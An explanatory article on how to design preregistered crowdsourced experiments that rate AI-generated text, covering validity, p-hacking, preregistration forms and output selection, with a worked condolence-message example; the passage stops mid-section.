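# Preregistered crowdsourced experiments for evaluating AI-generated text: design and pitfalls

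## What these experiments are and why people run them

A preregistered crowdsourced experiment on AI-generated text tests how people judge writing by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers gather texts from two or more sources, which may be two models, one model under two sets of instructions, or a model and human writers. They pay many people over the internet to judge the texts, then compare the results. The aim is nearly always to find out whether text from one source is better, warmer, funnier or more convincing than text from another. Before any judgments come in, the researchers publish a plan that states what they expect and how they will analyse the data.

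Empathy is a well-studied case. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had three models and a group of paid writers with a psychology background answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters gave the human replies an average of 3.71 for empathy and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. AI replies also rated higher in two reviews that the team cites, in all 19 effect sizes of one and in 13 of 15 studies in the other. The team then broke each reply into small moves, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing the post, and found that one fixed sequence of moves fitted 83 to 90% of the models' replies. Human replies varied much more, a difference that the ratings alone would not have shown.

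These experiments use up to three kinds of evidence. Text measures are numbers a program computes from a text, such as its length, readability or similarity to other texts. Crowd ratings are people's judgments on a scale, or their choices between two texts. Written reasons are raters' short explanations for those judgments.

### Why researchers ask people

Text measures are not enough to assess most of the qualities that matter here, although they are cheap and anyone can recompute them. The standard measures in language technology score a text by its resemblance to a human-written reference, and Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) point out in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that this works less well the more open-ended the task. For example, a letter of sympathy has many more good versions than a weather report, and most of them share few words.

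Researchers have more recently begun using LLM judges, language models that score or compare texts in place of people. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. In 2025, LLM judges were more common than human evaluation for the first time, appearing in 46% of papers compared with 43%. Only 16% of that year's papers checked the judges against people. This check matters because a judge can have the same biases as the model it is judging. In the writing experiment in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), automatic scorers disagreed about the ranking and systematically favoured text from language models, so the team relied on human ratings. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) kept its LLM judges and tested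 them in a preregistered follow-up, which asked people to choose between conversations to see whether they would pick the ones the judges had scored as more empathic.

Human ratings are still not a gold standard. Gehrmann and colleagues also complain that human evaluations vary a great deal and that poor documentation makes them hard to replicate. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers going back to 1981 and found recurring concerns about inconsistent criteria, biased or inexpert raters, and mistakes in running the study. Their suggested remedies include preregistration and piloting.

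Ratings are also limited in what they can show. Gehrmann and colleagues separate intrinsic evaluation, which judges a text by itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures what the text does to people who use it. A stranger's opinion that a message sounds comforting is intrinsic evidence, and it doesn't show whether the message comforted a widow who read it. Finding that out requires extrinsic evaluation, which is much more expensive.

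### An example: eighty condolence messages

Suppose a company wants to know which of two chatbots, A and B, writes warmer condolence messages. Its researchers describe 40 situations (a colleague has lost her father, a neighbour's son has died in an accident) and have each chatbot write one message for each, making 80 messages. They recruit 400 people online. Each person reads ten messages and rates the warmth of each from 1 to 7, which gives 4,000 ratings, or 50 per message. The raters also write a sentence or two explaining their ratings, and a program computes the length and readability of each message.

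Chatbot A and chatbot B are the two conditions, the versions being compared. Each message is an item, the unit a rater judges. In some designs, the item is a pair of messages and the rater picks one. Warmth is the attribute, the quality raters assess. A rater is anyone who judges items, expert or not. Some studies use both experts and non-experts, such as *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which compares AI and human fiction.

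The 400 raters in the example are crowd workers, whom researchers recruit and pay through an online platform. For years the best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks that Amazon closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Several recent studies recruit through a competitor, Prolific. The pay is modest and the tasks are short. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, paid each worker £1.00 to rate five pieces of relationship advice, which took a median of nine minutes. Workers may now pass such tasks to a chatbot, though the best direct evidence so far suggests that few submissions involve AI. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked workers' ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions and found AI help in about 1% of them.

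Raters in the condolence study do not learn which chatbot wrote which message. This blind rating is meant to keep opinions about the author from affecting judgments of the text. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested the effect of the byline directly. Its 556 raters judged literary style with no author's name, with the true one, or with human and AI labels swapped. The swapped labels revealed a bias in favour of work labelled as human. Research on empathy has often found the same penalty for an AI label. Festor and colleagues found a smaller penalty. AI-written advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for overall quality under a human label and 3.91 under an AI label, and the effect of the label across all texts (p = .038) did not meet the team's significance threshold of .01. The size of the bias evidently depends on the setting. Hiding the author usually has no drawback, so it makes sense unless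 the study is about the label itself.

### Two meanings of "mixed-method"

Researchers use the term "mixed-method" in two senses. In the stricter sense, a single study collects both numbers and qualitative material, such as interviews or free text, and brings the two together. Kajamaa, Mattick and de la Croix (2020) take this definition from the health and education literature in *How to … do mixed‐methods research*. In the looser sense, a study combines different kinds of measurement that all produce numbers, such as text measures and ratings. Some methodologists would reserve the term "multiple methods" for that. Kajamaa and colleagues concede that nobody has settled the definitions, and "mixed-method" here covers both.

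The writing experiment with the biased scorers fits the looser sense, because programs measured how alike the texts were and people rated their creativity without knowing the source. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) fits the stricter sense. In that study, 57 employees of one company compared AI answers with versions that a second model had rewritten to remove harmful content. They chose the rewritten version 66.8% of the time. They also gave 1,083 open-ended responses, and 17 of them were interviewed. The open-ended responses revealed reasons for the choices that the percentage alone could not. Participants marked answers down for typing and punctuation errors, and they preferred the original when the rewritten version was safe but no longer addressed the question.

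The condolence study is mixed-method in both senses, since it has readability scores, ratings and reasons.

### Preregistration

Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, design, data exclusion rules and analysis plan before collecting data, and submitting the document to a site that time-stamps it. The researchers then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any divergences in the final publication, which *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) includes in its definition.

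Once the researchers in the condolence study have their 4,000 ratings, they could exclude people who answered quickly, exclude the situations involving children, or compare only messages of similar length. Each choice is defensible, and each gives a slightly different result. If they choose after seeing the data, they may pick an analysis that favours chatbot A by luck, perhaps without noticing that they made a choice. Preregistration prevents most of these after-the-fact choices. It also separates confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis in a way fixed beforehand, from exploratory analysis, which the researchers devise after looking at the data. Exploratory analysis is legitimate and often the source of new ideas, but a pattern found that way needs to be tested on new data before anyone relies on it.

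Preregistration also lets readers see when the researchers' predictions were wrong. Festor and colleagues registered six hypotheses for their first experiment. Among other things, they predicted that satisfaction with the advice would depend only on whether it was labelled as human or AI, and that the true author would not affect ratings of cognitive empathy, the impression that the writer understood the other person's state of mind. The results supported none of the six in full. Advice written by the AI was rated higher on both measures, and the label had no clear effect on either. Without the registration, the team could easily have presented these results as what they had expected.

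Preregistration came to language technology late. When van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the field's main archive of papers, they found four that mentioned it. An imperfect plan can still be useful, and they accept changes as long as the final report lists them with reasons. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* explains why the team dropped automatic scoring of creativity from the main analysis, although they had registered it alongside human ratings.

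### Four kinds of validity

A study can follow its plan exactly and still support the wrong conclusion. Validity is the extent to which the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it, and it is usually divided into four kinds, following the methodologists William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell. Researchers use these kinds well beyond psychology, for example in *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science*, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts them to trials of AI tools. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) stresses that the four are parallel, meaning that a study may be strong in one and weak in another, and the strength does not make up for the weakness.

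Construct validity concerns whether the study measured what it claims to have measured, in this case warmth. If chatbot A writes twice as much as chatbot B, raters might take length as a sign of effort and reward it, and the company would have learned which chatbot is wordier rather than which is warmer. Gueorguieva and colleagues raise this possibility for empathy, though length cannot fully explain their results, because one model averaged 147 words to the humans' 234 and still scored higher. The wording of the question matters as well. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, AI advice scored 4.08 and human advice 3.56 on the statement that the author detected the other person's emotional state, but there was no reliable difference on the statement that the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations. A single question about whether the advice was empathic would not have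 separated the two. Raters' written reasons can reveal this sort of confusion. In Candello and colleagues' study, they showed that some participants treated faithfulness to the original answer as if it meant relevance to the question.

Even when raters judge only warmth, the study still needs internal validity, which means that the model caused the difference between the conditions. If researchers tell chatbot A to "write a kind, personal note" but tell chatbot B only to "write a condolence message", any difference in warmth could come from the instructions, the model or both. Real studies have milder versions of this problem. Gueorguieva and colleagues gave their models a 150-word limit but gave their human writers no length target, so their comparison is partly between different instructions.

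Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the researchers have estimated the uncertainty correctly. The 4,000 ratings come from only 400 people and concern only 80 messages, so they are not independent. Ratings of the same message resemble each other because some messages are better than others. In Festor and colleagues' data, about 19% of the variation in quality ratings lay between texts and another 29% between raters. If the condolence messages differ to the same degree, then by a rough calculation the standard error of the gap between A and B (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about three times what 4,000 independent ratings would give. The true factor would be somewhat smaller if a difficult situation lowers the ratings of both chatbots' messages. Either way, an analysis that ignores the grouping could easily lead researchers to conclude that one chatbot is better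 when the two are equally good.

External validity is how far the result applies to other texts, people and models. If most of the 40 situations involve the death of an elderly parent, the experiment could miss that chatbot A is clumsy about suicide. The raters were not grieving, and people who are might judge the replies differently. The company behind chatbot B may release a new version next month, and the result might not hold for it. A finding that a model beats humans also depends a good deal on which humans wrote the replies. The paid writers in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study mentioned an experience of their own in 17.2% of replies, while the Reddit users in their second study did so in 68.2%.

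*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as information about one configuration and limiting the claim accordingly. The condolence study, for example, might report that English-speaking Prolific workers who did not know the source rated messages from the March version of chatbot A for these 40 situations an average of 0.4 points warmer on a seven-point scale than those from chatbot B (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6).

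## Writing the preregistration

A preregistration limits choices that readers of the finished paper cannot see. In the condolence study, the three yes-or-no choices about quick raters, situations involving children and message length make eight possible analyses. Each produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two chatbots were equally warm. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below .05, so a single test on two equally warm chatbots gives a false positive 5% of the time.

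If there is no real difference and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive among k tests is 1 − 0.95^k. For eight tests this is 34%. If the raters also scored sincerity and the researchers were willing to report either attribute, there would be 16 tests and the probability would be 56%. Analyses of the same ratings are not independent, so the true probabilities for the condolence study would be lower, though still above 5%.

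P-hacking is trying analyses until one gives a significant result and reporting only that one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives the example of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, whose findings on eating behaviour shaped public policy. Investigators found that the lab had often split and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Eighteen papers were retracted, and the head of the lab, Brian Wansink, resigned.

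A researcher can unintentionally produce a misleading p-value even by running only one analysis, if they chose it after looking at the data and would have chosen another had the data looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths", after a story by Jorge Luis Borges. A related problem is hypothesizing after the results are known, or HARKing, in which researchers change the hypothesis to fit a pattern they found and write it up as though they had predicted it. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux distinguish HARKing from a fishing expedition, in which researchers keep the hypothesis and change the experiment until it works.

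### Filling in the AsPredicted form

AsPredicted is a website where researchers answer nine short questions about a study and receive a time-stamped PDF with its own web address. It has no searchable directory, as ZBW's *AsPredicted*, a library guide to the service, points out, so readers can find a plan only if someone gives them the link. The Open Science Framework (OSF), a larger registry, offers the same questions as the *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org*. The researchers in the condolence study might fill it in like this:

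| Field | Entry for the condolence study |
|---|---|
| Data collection | No data yet. The researchers will generate the messages and recruit raters after submitting the form. |
| Hypothesis | Raters will give chatbot A's messages a higher average warmth score than chatbot B's. |
| Dependent variable | The answer to "How warm is this message?", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). One score per rater per message. |
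| Conditions | Two: chatbot A and chatbot B. Each rater reads five messages from each, in random order, about ten different situations, without learning the source. |
| Analyses | A regression of warmth on chatbot that allows for differences between raters, situations and messages (exact formula here). Two-sided test, threshold .05. The result supports the hypothesis only if chatbot A scores higher. |
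| Outliers and exclusions | Drop all ratings from anyone who finishes in under three minutes or fails both attention questions. Drop nothing else. |
| Sample size | 400 raters after exclusions, with a replacement for each person dropped. No look at the warmth scores before then. |
| Other | Exploratory: message length, readability and written reasons. Also the prompts, model versions and settings. |
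| Name and type of study | "Warmth of condolence messages from two chatbots"; experiment. |

The data collection field offers three options: "Yes", "No" and "It's complicated". The third is for researchers who already have some data but think the plan is still valid. It would be the honest answer for researchers who had already generated and read the chatbots' messages, because they would have a fair idea which chatbot was warmer.

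The hypothesis needs a direction and a named attribute. Almost any significant result would fit "the chatbots will differ in quality". The dependent variable field should include any cut-off, as van Miltenburg and colleagues advise. For example, researchers who plan to report the share of messages that people found "warm" have to say whether "warm" starts at a score of 5 or 6. The conditions field is worded for studies that assign participants to conditions, such as a drug or a placebo. In the condolence study, the messages belong to conditions instead, so the entry has to explain what each rater sees.

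Writing "a regression" in the analysis field is not enough, because it doesn't specify which differences between raters and messages the model accounts for. Exclusion rules need to be just as specific. A three-minute limit, for example, is somewhat arbitrary, but setting it in advance prevents researchers from choosing a limit that favours one chatbot after they have seen the results.

The sample size field prevents optional stopping, in which researchers check the results as they come in and stop collecting data once the results are favorable. Testing at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%. The form doesn't require a justification for the sample size, but a sample-size calculation is worth adding.

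### Planning for the written reasons

The preregistration form suits numerical data better than free text. For qualitative research, van Miltenburg and colleagues reproduce a list of extra items by Haven and van Grootel. Researchers state the aim of the work, the role of theory, and the tradition they work in, such as grounded theory, in which researchers derive categories from the data. They then describe the type of data, how they will choose the sample and why, whether they want it to be varied or uniform, and what will make them stop collecting data. They also upload the interview guide or other script. Haven and van Grootel regard the plan as something researchers update during the project, because qualitative work usually develops theory rather than testing it.

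In the condolence study, the raters will write thousands of comments, and the researchers might read only some. A useful plan would say that two people will read 400 randomly chosen comments, half about each chatbot, without seeing the scores or the source. It would also say whether the readers start with fixed categories ("mentions the dead person", "sounds like a greeting card") or develop them along the way. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest similar questions for error analysis, including how many judges will take part, whether they have training, and how the team will check their reliability. They also suggest writing down which errors the team expects, since people tend to find what they are looking for. Any claim about the raters' reasons that the researchers want to test, such as that raters call chatbot B generic more often, belongs with the other hypotheses.

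### Registered reports

AsPredicted does not review the plans researchers submit. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the study begins and can ask for changes. Once they accept it, the journal guarantees publication whatever the result, as long as the researchers carry out the study as planned. The researchers may still depart from the plan if they say so in the final paper.

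A registered report has two advantages over an ordinary preregistration. Reviewers can catch a design flaw while it is still easy to fix, such as a prompt that tells only chatbot A to be kind. The guarantee of publication whatever the results also counters publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues, in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses, so the guarantee might not explain the whole gap.

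In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no language technology journal that offered registered reports. For studies of AI text, a review that takes several months can also end after the model version in the plan has been retired.

### What language models change

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that preregistration is more important when experiments use language models, because researchers can try another version in seconds for a few cents instead of having to recruit more people, as psychologists usually do. Vaccaro disagrees with economists who had written that an experiment costing a dollar hardly needs preregistration. The paper covers experiments in which models stand in for human participants, but most of the choices it lists also arise when a model writes the texts for people to rate.

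She demonstrates the problem with anchoring, the tendency for a number people have just seen to pull their estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. Some of this range probably reflects real differences between questions and anchors, so it overstates the effect of arbitrary choices. Still, a researcher could have picked three models and reported "consistent evidence" for anchoring, or for its absence.

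For the condolence study, the plan should therefore contain:

- the exact version of each chatbot and the dates of access, since companies can change a model's behaviour without changing its name
- the full text of every prompt, word for word
- the decoding settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and the maximum length
- the number of messages per situation, and a rule for choosing among them if there is more than one
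- the definition of an invalid message, such as a refusal or a reply that stops mid-sentence, and what happens next
- the history of the pilot, including how many prompts and models the researchers tried

The preregistration should state how messages will be chosen. Otherwise, the researchers could generate ten per chatbot for each situation, then use chatbot A's best and chatbot B's first. A simple rule is to use the first message, retry once with identical settings if it is invalid, and drop the situation for both chatbots if the retry also fails. The preregistration should also list the prompts tried in the pilot. Trying fifteen is legitimate, but readers should know if only the fifteenth made chatbot A look warmer.

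A plan also needs a rule for changes. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (October 2026) allowed a change only if it left the exact requests to the models, their order and the scoring untouched, and each change required a note and a dry run. Anything else required a new registration. The paper still lists two exceptions. The team waived a stopping rule for one stage, and while auditing the paper they discovered that part of their rule for judging claims was incomplete. A claim about one of the models failed on one reading of the rule and was inconclusive on a narrower reading, and they had to settle this after seeing the outputs.

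If a language model also scores the messages or sorts the written reasons, its prompt and version need to be in the plan too. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models they tested, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. A researcher choosing among the models and a few rephrased prompts could get a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Better models released since then may not remove the risk, because a model's labelling performance explained only a small part of it. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering the configuration and reporting every combination tried.

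### Registering for the next model

Ordinary preregistration relies on the data not existing yet. If the data come from a language model that is already available, the researchers could have run the whole analysis before registering it. Thomas and colleagues propose committing to a model that has not been released yet. The researchers settle the prompts and the analysis using current models, register them with a description of which future models are eligible, and run the analysis on the first eligible model released.

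The description has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming model families, setting limits on criteria such as price, benchmark scores and the share of invalid outputs, and including a rule for handling new families. They adapted the AsPredicted form for this purpose. The answer to "Has any data been collected?" is "no" because the model that will produce the data does not exist yet.

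They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, imagining a researcher who wants a false result. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews as human or AI-written. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the team took the true share of AI reviews to be 0% and counted a result of 3% or more as a successful hack. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The imagined researcher wants to show that a diet programme between the two days worked, but there was no programme. The second day should therefore have fewer calories about 50% of the time, and the team counted a result of 53% or more as a successful hack.

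The team ran both tasks with 11 configurations, which differed in their prompts, settings and number of items per request. One prompt, for example, described the diet programme as promising. The team used 20 models from four companies, of which 14 predated its own preregistration on 25 March 2026 and six came after it. For each hack, the team checked whether the same configuration also hacked the next model.

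| Test | Hacks | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
| Both tasks, first model after registration | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

The last row shows the preregistered test. Seven configurations had hacked GPT 5.4, the last model before the registration, and only one worked on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model after it. The confidence intervals for the other two rows are wide, from 53.5% to 87.5% for the reviews and from 58.2% to 83.7% for the diaries. The failure rate stayed at 60% or more when the imaginary researcher picked configurations strategically, and at 50% or more within each company's models, though some of those comparisons rest on very few hacks.

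The threshold for counting a result as a hack was low. With 100 pairs of diaries, a one-sided test becomes significant only at 59%, and just two of the 184 usable diary results reached that level. Most of the 44 hacks were therefore shifts of a few points, too small to be statistically significant. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, and report that the protocol generally held up at other thresholds. The diary results do support the protocol's main assumption. A configuration that had hacked one model hacked the next 27% of the time, barely more than the 24% rate across all usable results, so success on an old model was almost no help with a new one.

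Waiting for a newer model would not be enough, because four of the six later models were open to at least one of the 11 configurations. A researcher who had not committed to a configuration could have searched until they found such a one. The wait would have been short, with a median of about ten days for someone registering on a random day during the study period.

The protocol does not suit the condolence study's main question, because the company wants to know whether to buy chatbot A or B, and a result for the next model to come out would not tell it. The same applies to an audit of a product already in use, or a replication of an earlier study with the same model. The protocol is also less necessary when people do the rating, because their answers don't exist before the study, although the researchers should still register the rules for generating the texts. It fits better when a model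 does the measuring, for example if an LLM judge scored all 80 messages for warmth. It might also suit a general claim, such as that chatbots write warmer messages than people do, but Thomas and colleagues tested only two-way classification, not free-text writing.

### The debate in language technology

Van Miltenburg and colleagues argued in 2021 that language researchers should preregister their work, and specifically suggested registering human evaluations of a system's output. Søgaard and colleagues responded in 2023 with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who supports preregistration, and Socart, who has doubts.

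Socart's most practical objection is that researchers can explore first and register later. He imagines the Greek physician Hippocrates examining soldiers with brain injuries, noticing which of his two hypotheses looks promising, and registering only that one. Zeny replies that Hippocrates should register before collecting data. Socart answers that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and most papers in the field reuse existing datasets. This is a serious problem for benchmark research. Rating experiments mostly avoid it because each collects new judgments, but a large unreported pilot would reintroduce it. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that no registry can stop someone from registering a finished study or filing several versions of a plan. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, which makes filing several versions harder.

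Preregistration may also push researchers towards safe, predictable hypotheses. Much good work on language models begins with curiosity about what a model can do, and Gelman and Loken say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote this, agree that it applies to their field, and propose following exploratory work with a preregistered test. This seems right for rating studies, where such a test is usually affordable, but the incentive Socart describes will remain if reviewers come to treat registration as a mark of prestige.

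Socart also suggests that researchers who publicly commit to a hypothesis will defend it harder, which could increase p-hacking. Søgaard and colleagues offer no data on this. The relationship-advice experiment described earlier is a counterexample, since the paper reported that none of its six registered predictions fully held up. The two sides also disagree about flag-planting, the rush to claim an idea first. Van Miltenburg and colleagues expect less of it if journals accept plans in advance, while Socart points out that registering an idea takes less work than testing it, so people might claim more ideas. Keeping a plan private until publication partly addresses this.

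Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring preregistration only for confirmatory research where a mistake could do serious harm, as in medical or legal applications. They argue that errors elsewhere matter less because others can quickly rerun the experiments and correct them. Crowd ratings are harder to rerun, since repeating the condolence study would mean paying another 400 people. The preregistration they propose would also be peer-reviewed, like a registered report, which takes far more work than answering nine questions on AsPredicted. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that, in their experience, preregistration adds little work to a project, particularly if an ethics board already wants a similar description. There is a strong case for using the short form for a rating study, even without a strong case for compulsory review.

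### How often researchers depart from their plans

Most of the evidence on whether researchers follow their preregistrations comes from psychology, and it is discouraging. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined papers that had earned a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they could not identify the final version or basic details were missing. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one departure that was not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the exclusions (12).

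Those were early adopters, but later work has found similar problems. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared plans and papers for 300 studies and found frequent undisclosed departures, with no clear improvement over time. Many plans lacked the detail needed to carry out the study. Longer templates generally produced better plans, which is a reason to attach a full analysis script to the short AsPredicted form. *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that in a sample of 459 preregistered studies, more than half of the articles omitted planned hypotheses or added new ones.

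Many departures from the plan are harmless. In one study that Claesen and colleagues examined, the researchers had planned for 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and said so. In another, the researchers removed four people who had clearly misunderstood the task, although the plan had no rule for this, and reported that keeping them would not have changed any of the results. Reporting the analysis both ways would also suit the condolence study if, say, a group of raters turned out to have misread the scale.

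Undisclosed changes go unnoticed partly because few people check for them. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registration in the previous two years. Comparing the documents is slow, and authors may not notice their own departures from the plan. The RegCheck tool automates part of the comparison. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the exclusions, and the software finds the relevant passages in the plan and the paper. A language model then judges whether they agree, and the tool shows the passages so that the user can check the judgment. Authors can run it on a draft before submitting it.

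### Whether preregistration reduces false positives

If preregistration prevents p-hacking, preregistered studies should have a smaller share of positive results. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The average effect was somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant. Vaccaro cites this study as evidence that preregistration is associated with smaller effects and more null results, but the study did not establish either.

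The preregistered studies were better in other ways. More of them included a sample-size calculation (55% compared with 23%), and their median sample was 216 people, compared with 116. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could hide a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size didn't change the result.

Earlier comparisons were more favourable to preregistration. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* reports a median effect of r = 0.16 in preregistered publications and r = 0.36 in the rest. That sample included some registered reports and did not match the studies by topic, so other differences may explain some of the gap. None of these comparisons can rule out that more careful researchers are more likely to preregister.

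The quality of the plan may explain some of the disagreement. For *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to the distribution of results, but studies that had also registered a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

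## Choosing the texts to be judged

A complete preregistration plan covers the choice of texts as well as the statistics, because that choice can change the result even if the analysis is correct.

### From prompts to items

The prompts should resemble the use that the researchers care about, and situations that researchers invent are likely to be tidier than real ones. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) built a pool of 100 political propositions, balanced between left and right, from issues that people had raised in real conversations with AI models. For the condolence study, researchers could similarly collect several hundred real requests for help with condolence messages and draw 40 at random.

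The right model settings also depend on the research question. Röttger and colleagues kept the defaults, including a temperature of 1, to match ordinary use. Lowering the temperature makes the text more predictable, so it may differ from what the product's users see.

In *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, Shimorina and Belz (2021) ask researchers to report how they selected outputs: by hand or with a script that picked them at random, with or without constraints to keep the sample representative. Taking every tenth output does not count as random. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend answering most of the datasheet's questions before the study begins. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) has a good example of a strict rule. Its sample texts were drawn at random from a frozen set of 1,024 per model, and nobody inspected them first.

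Choosing by hand is sometimes reasonable. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of Quebec French, used 1,761 items selected by hand to get a balanced set. But a person who reads a chatbot's replies before choosing among them can see which are good, and will find that hard to ignore.

### Picking the best outputs

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, measured the effect of hand-picking poems written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They gave it the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and it wrote several continuations of each. The two researchers agreed on the best continuation in one condition and drew one at random from the same outputs in the other. Judges then read ten pairs, each with a human poem and a GPT-2 poem. One group of 384 chose the poem they liked more, while another group of 185 tried to identify the source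 and could earn €0.50 for a correct answer.

| Average out of ten pairs | Hand-picked GPT-2 poems | Random GPT-2 poems |
|---|---|---|
| Judges preferred the human poem | 6.23 | 6.69 |
| Judges identified the source correctly | 5.37 | 6.55 |

Guessing would give an average score of 5 out of 10. Judges who saw the random poems clearly beat that, but judges who saw the hand-picked ones did not do significantly better than chance. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that people cannot tell AI poetry from human poetry, therefore applies only to poems that two people had chosen for their quality. Even for those poems, the evidence that judges were guessing was weak, because the data were only 1.8 times as likely if they were guessing as if they had some ability to tell the poems apart.

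If the quality of a model's outputs follows a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of twenty 1.87. Suppose the warmth of chatbot A's replies to the same situation has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Someone who always picked the warmest of ten would raise A's average by about 0.46 points, more than the 0.4-point gap in the earlier example. Even if the picker's judgments of warmth correlated only 0.5 with the raters', the average would still rise by about 0.23 points.

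Selecting outputs also changes what the experiment measures. Random outputs show what the model writes, while selected outputs show what a person can get from it with several attempts and some judgment. If the company plans to send messages automatically, only the random outputs are relevant. If its staff will ask for five drafts and send the best one, the experiment should have a member of staff choose from five drafts. Köbis and Mossink suggest having other participants choose, which would prevent the researchers' hopes from influencing the selection. Readers need to know how many candidates there were and what criteria were used, whoever makes the choice.

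Some researchers deliberately test text generated with little effort. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, used a one-sentence system prompt to get the sort of text likely to flood the internet. The researchers say that the poems do not show the best AI can do.

A program can also choose the texts, but its selection rule matters as much as a person's taste, so a description like "the best of 20" means little unless the rule is stated. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), each model wrote 20 replies to every social media message. One rule chose the reply closest in meaning to the real person's reply, and another chose the reply with the most human-like style. The two rules picked the same reply only about 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

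Selecting texts for one quality can change their other qualities. In a follow-up experiment, Röttger and colleagues had models write several versions of a political paragraph and used a program trained on readers' ratings to pick the one that best preserved the strength of the writer's opinion. The AI's tendency to make writers seem more extreme fell by 54.6%. But writers also seemed less clear and less confident than with ordinary AI help, and they preferred the AI version to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

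### Who wrote the human texts

"Human-written" texts vary widely with the skill and effort of their writers. In their first experiment, Köbis and Mossink hired 30 people on Prolific, at an average of €15 an hour, to continue a poem from two opening lines to at least eight lines. The task took about 11 minutes. Writers could also win €2 if judges later preferred their poem, but only one of each judge's ten choices counted for payment. GPT-2 received the same opening lines, but the researchers had trained it further on professional poetry and accepted only outputs with some poetic feature, such as rhyme or rhythm. They did not require this of the human poems.

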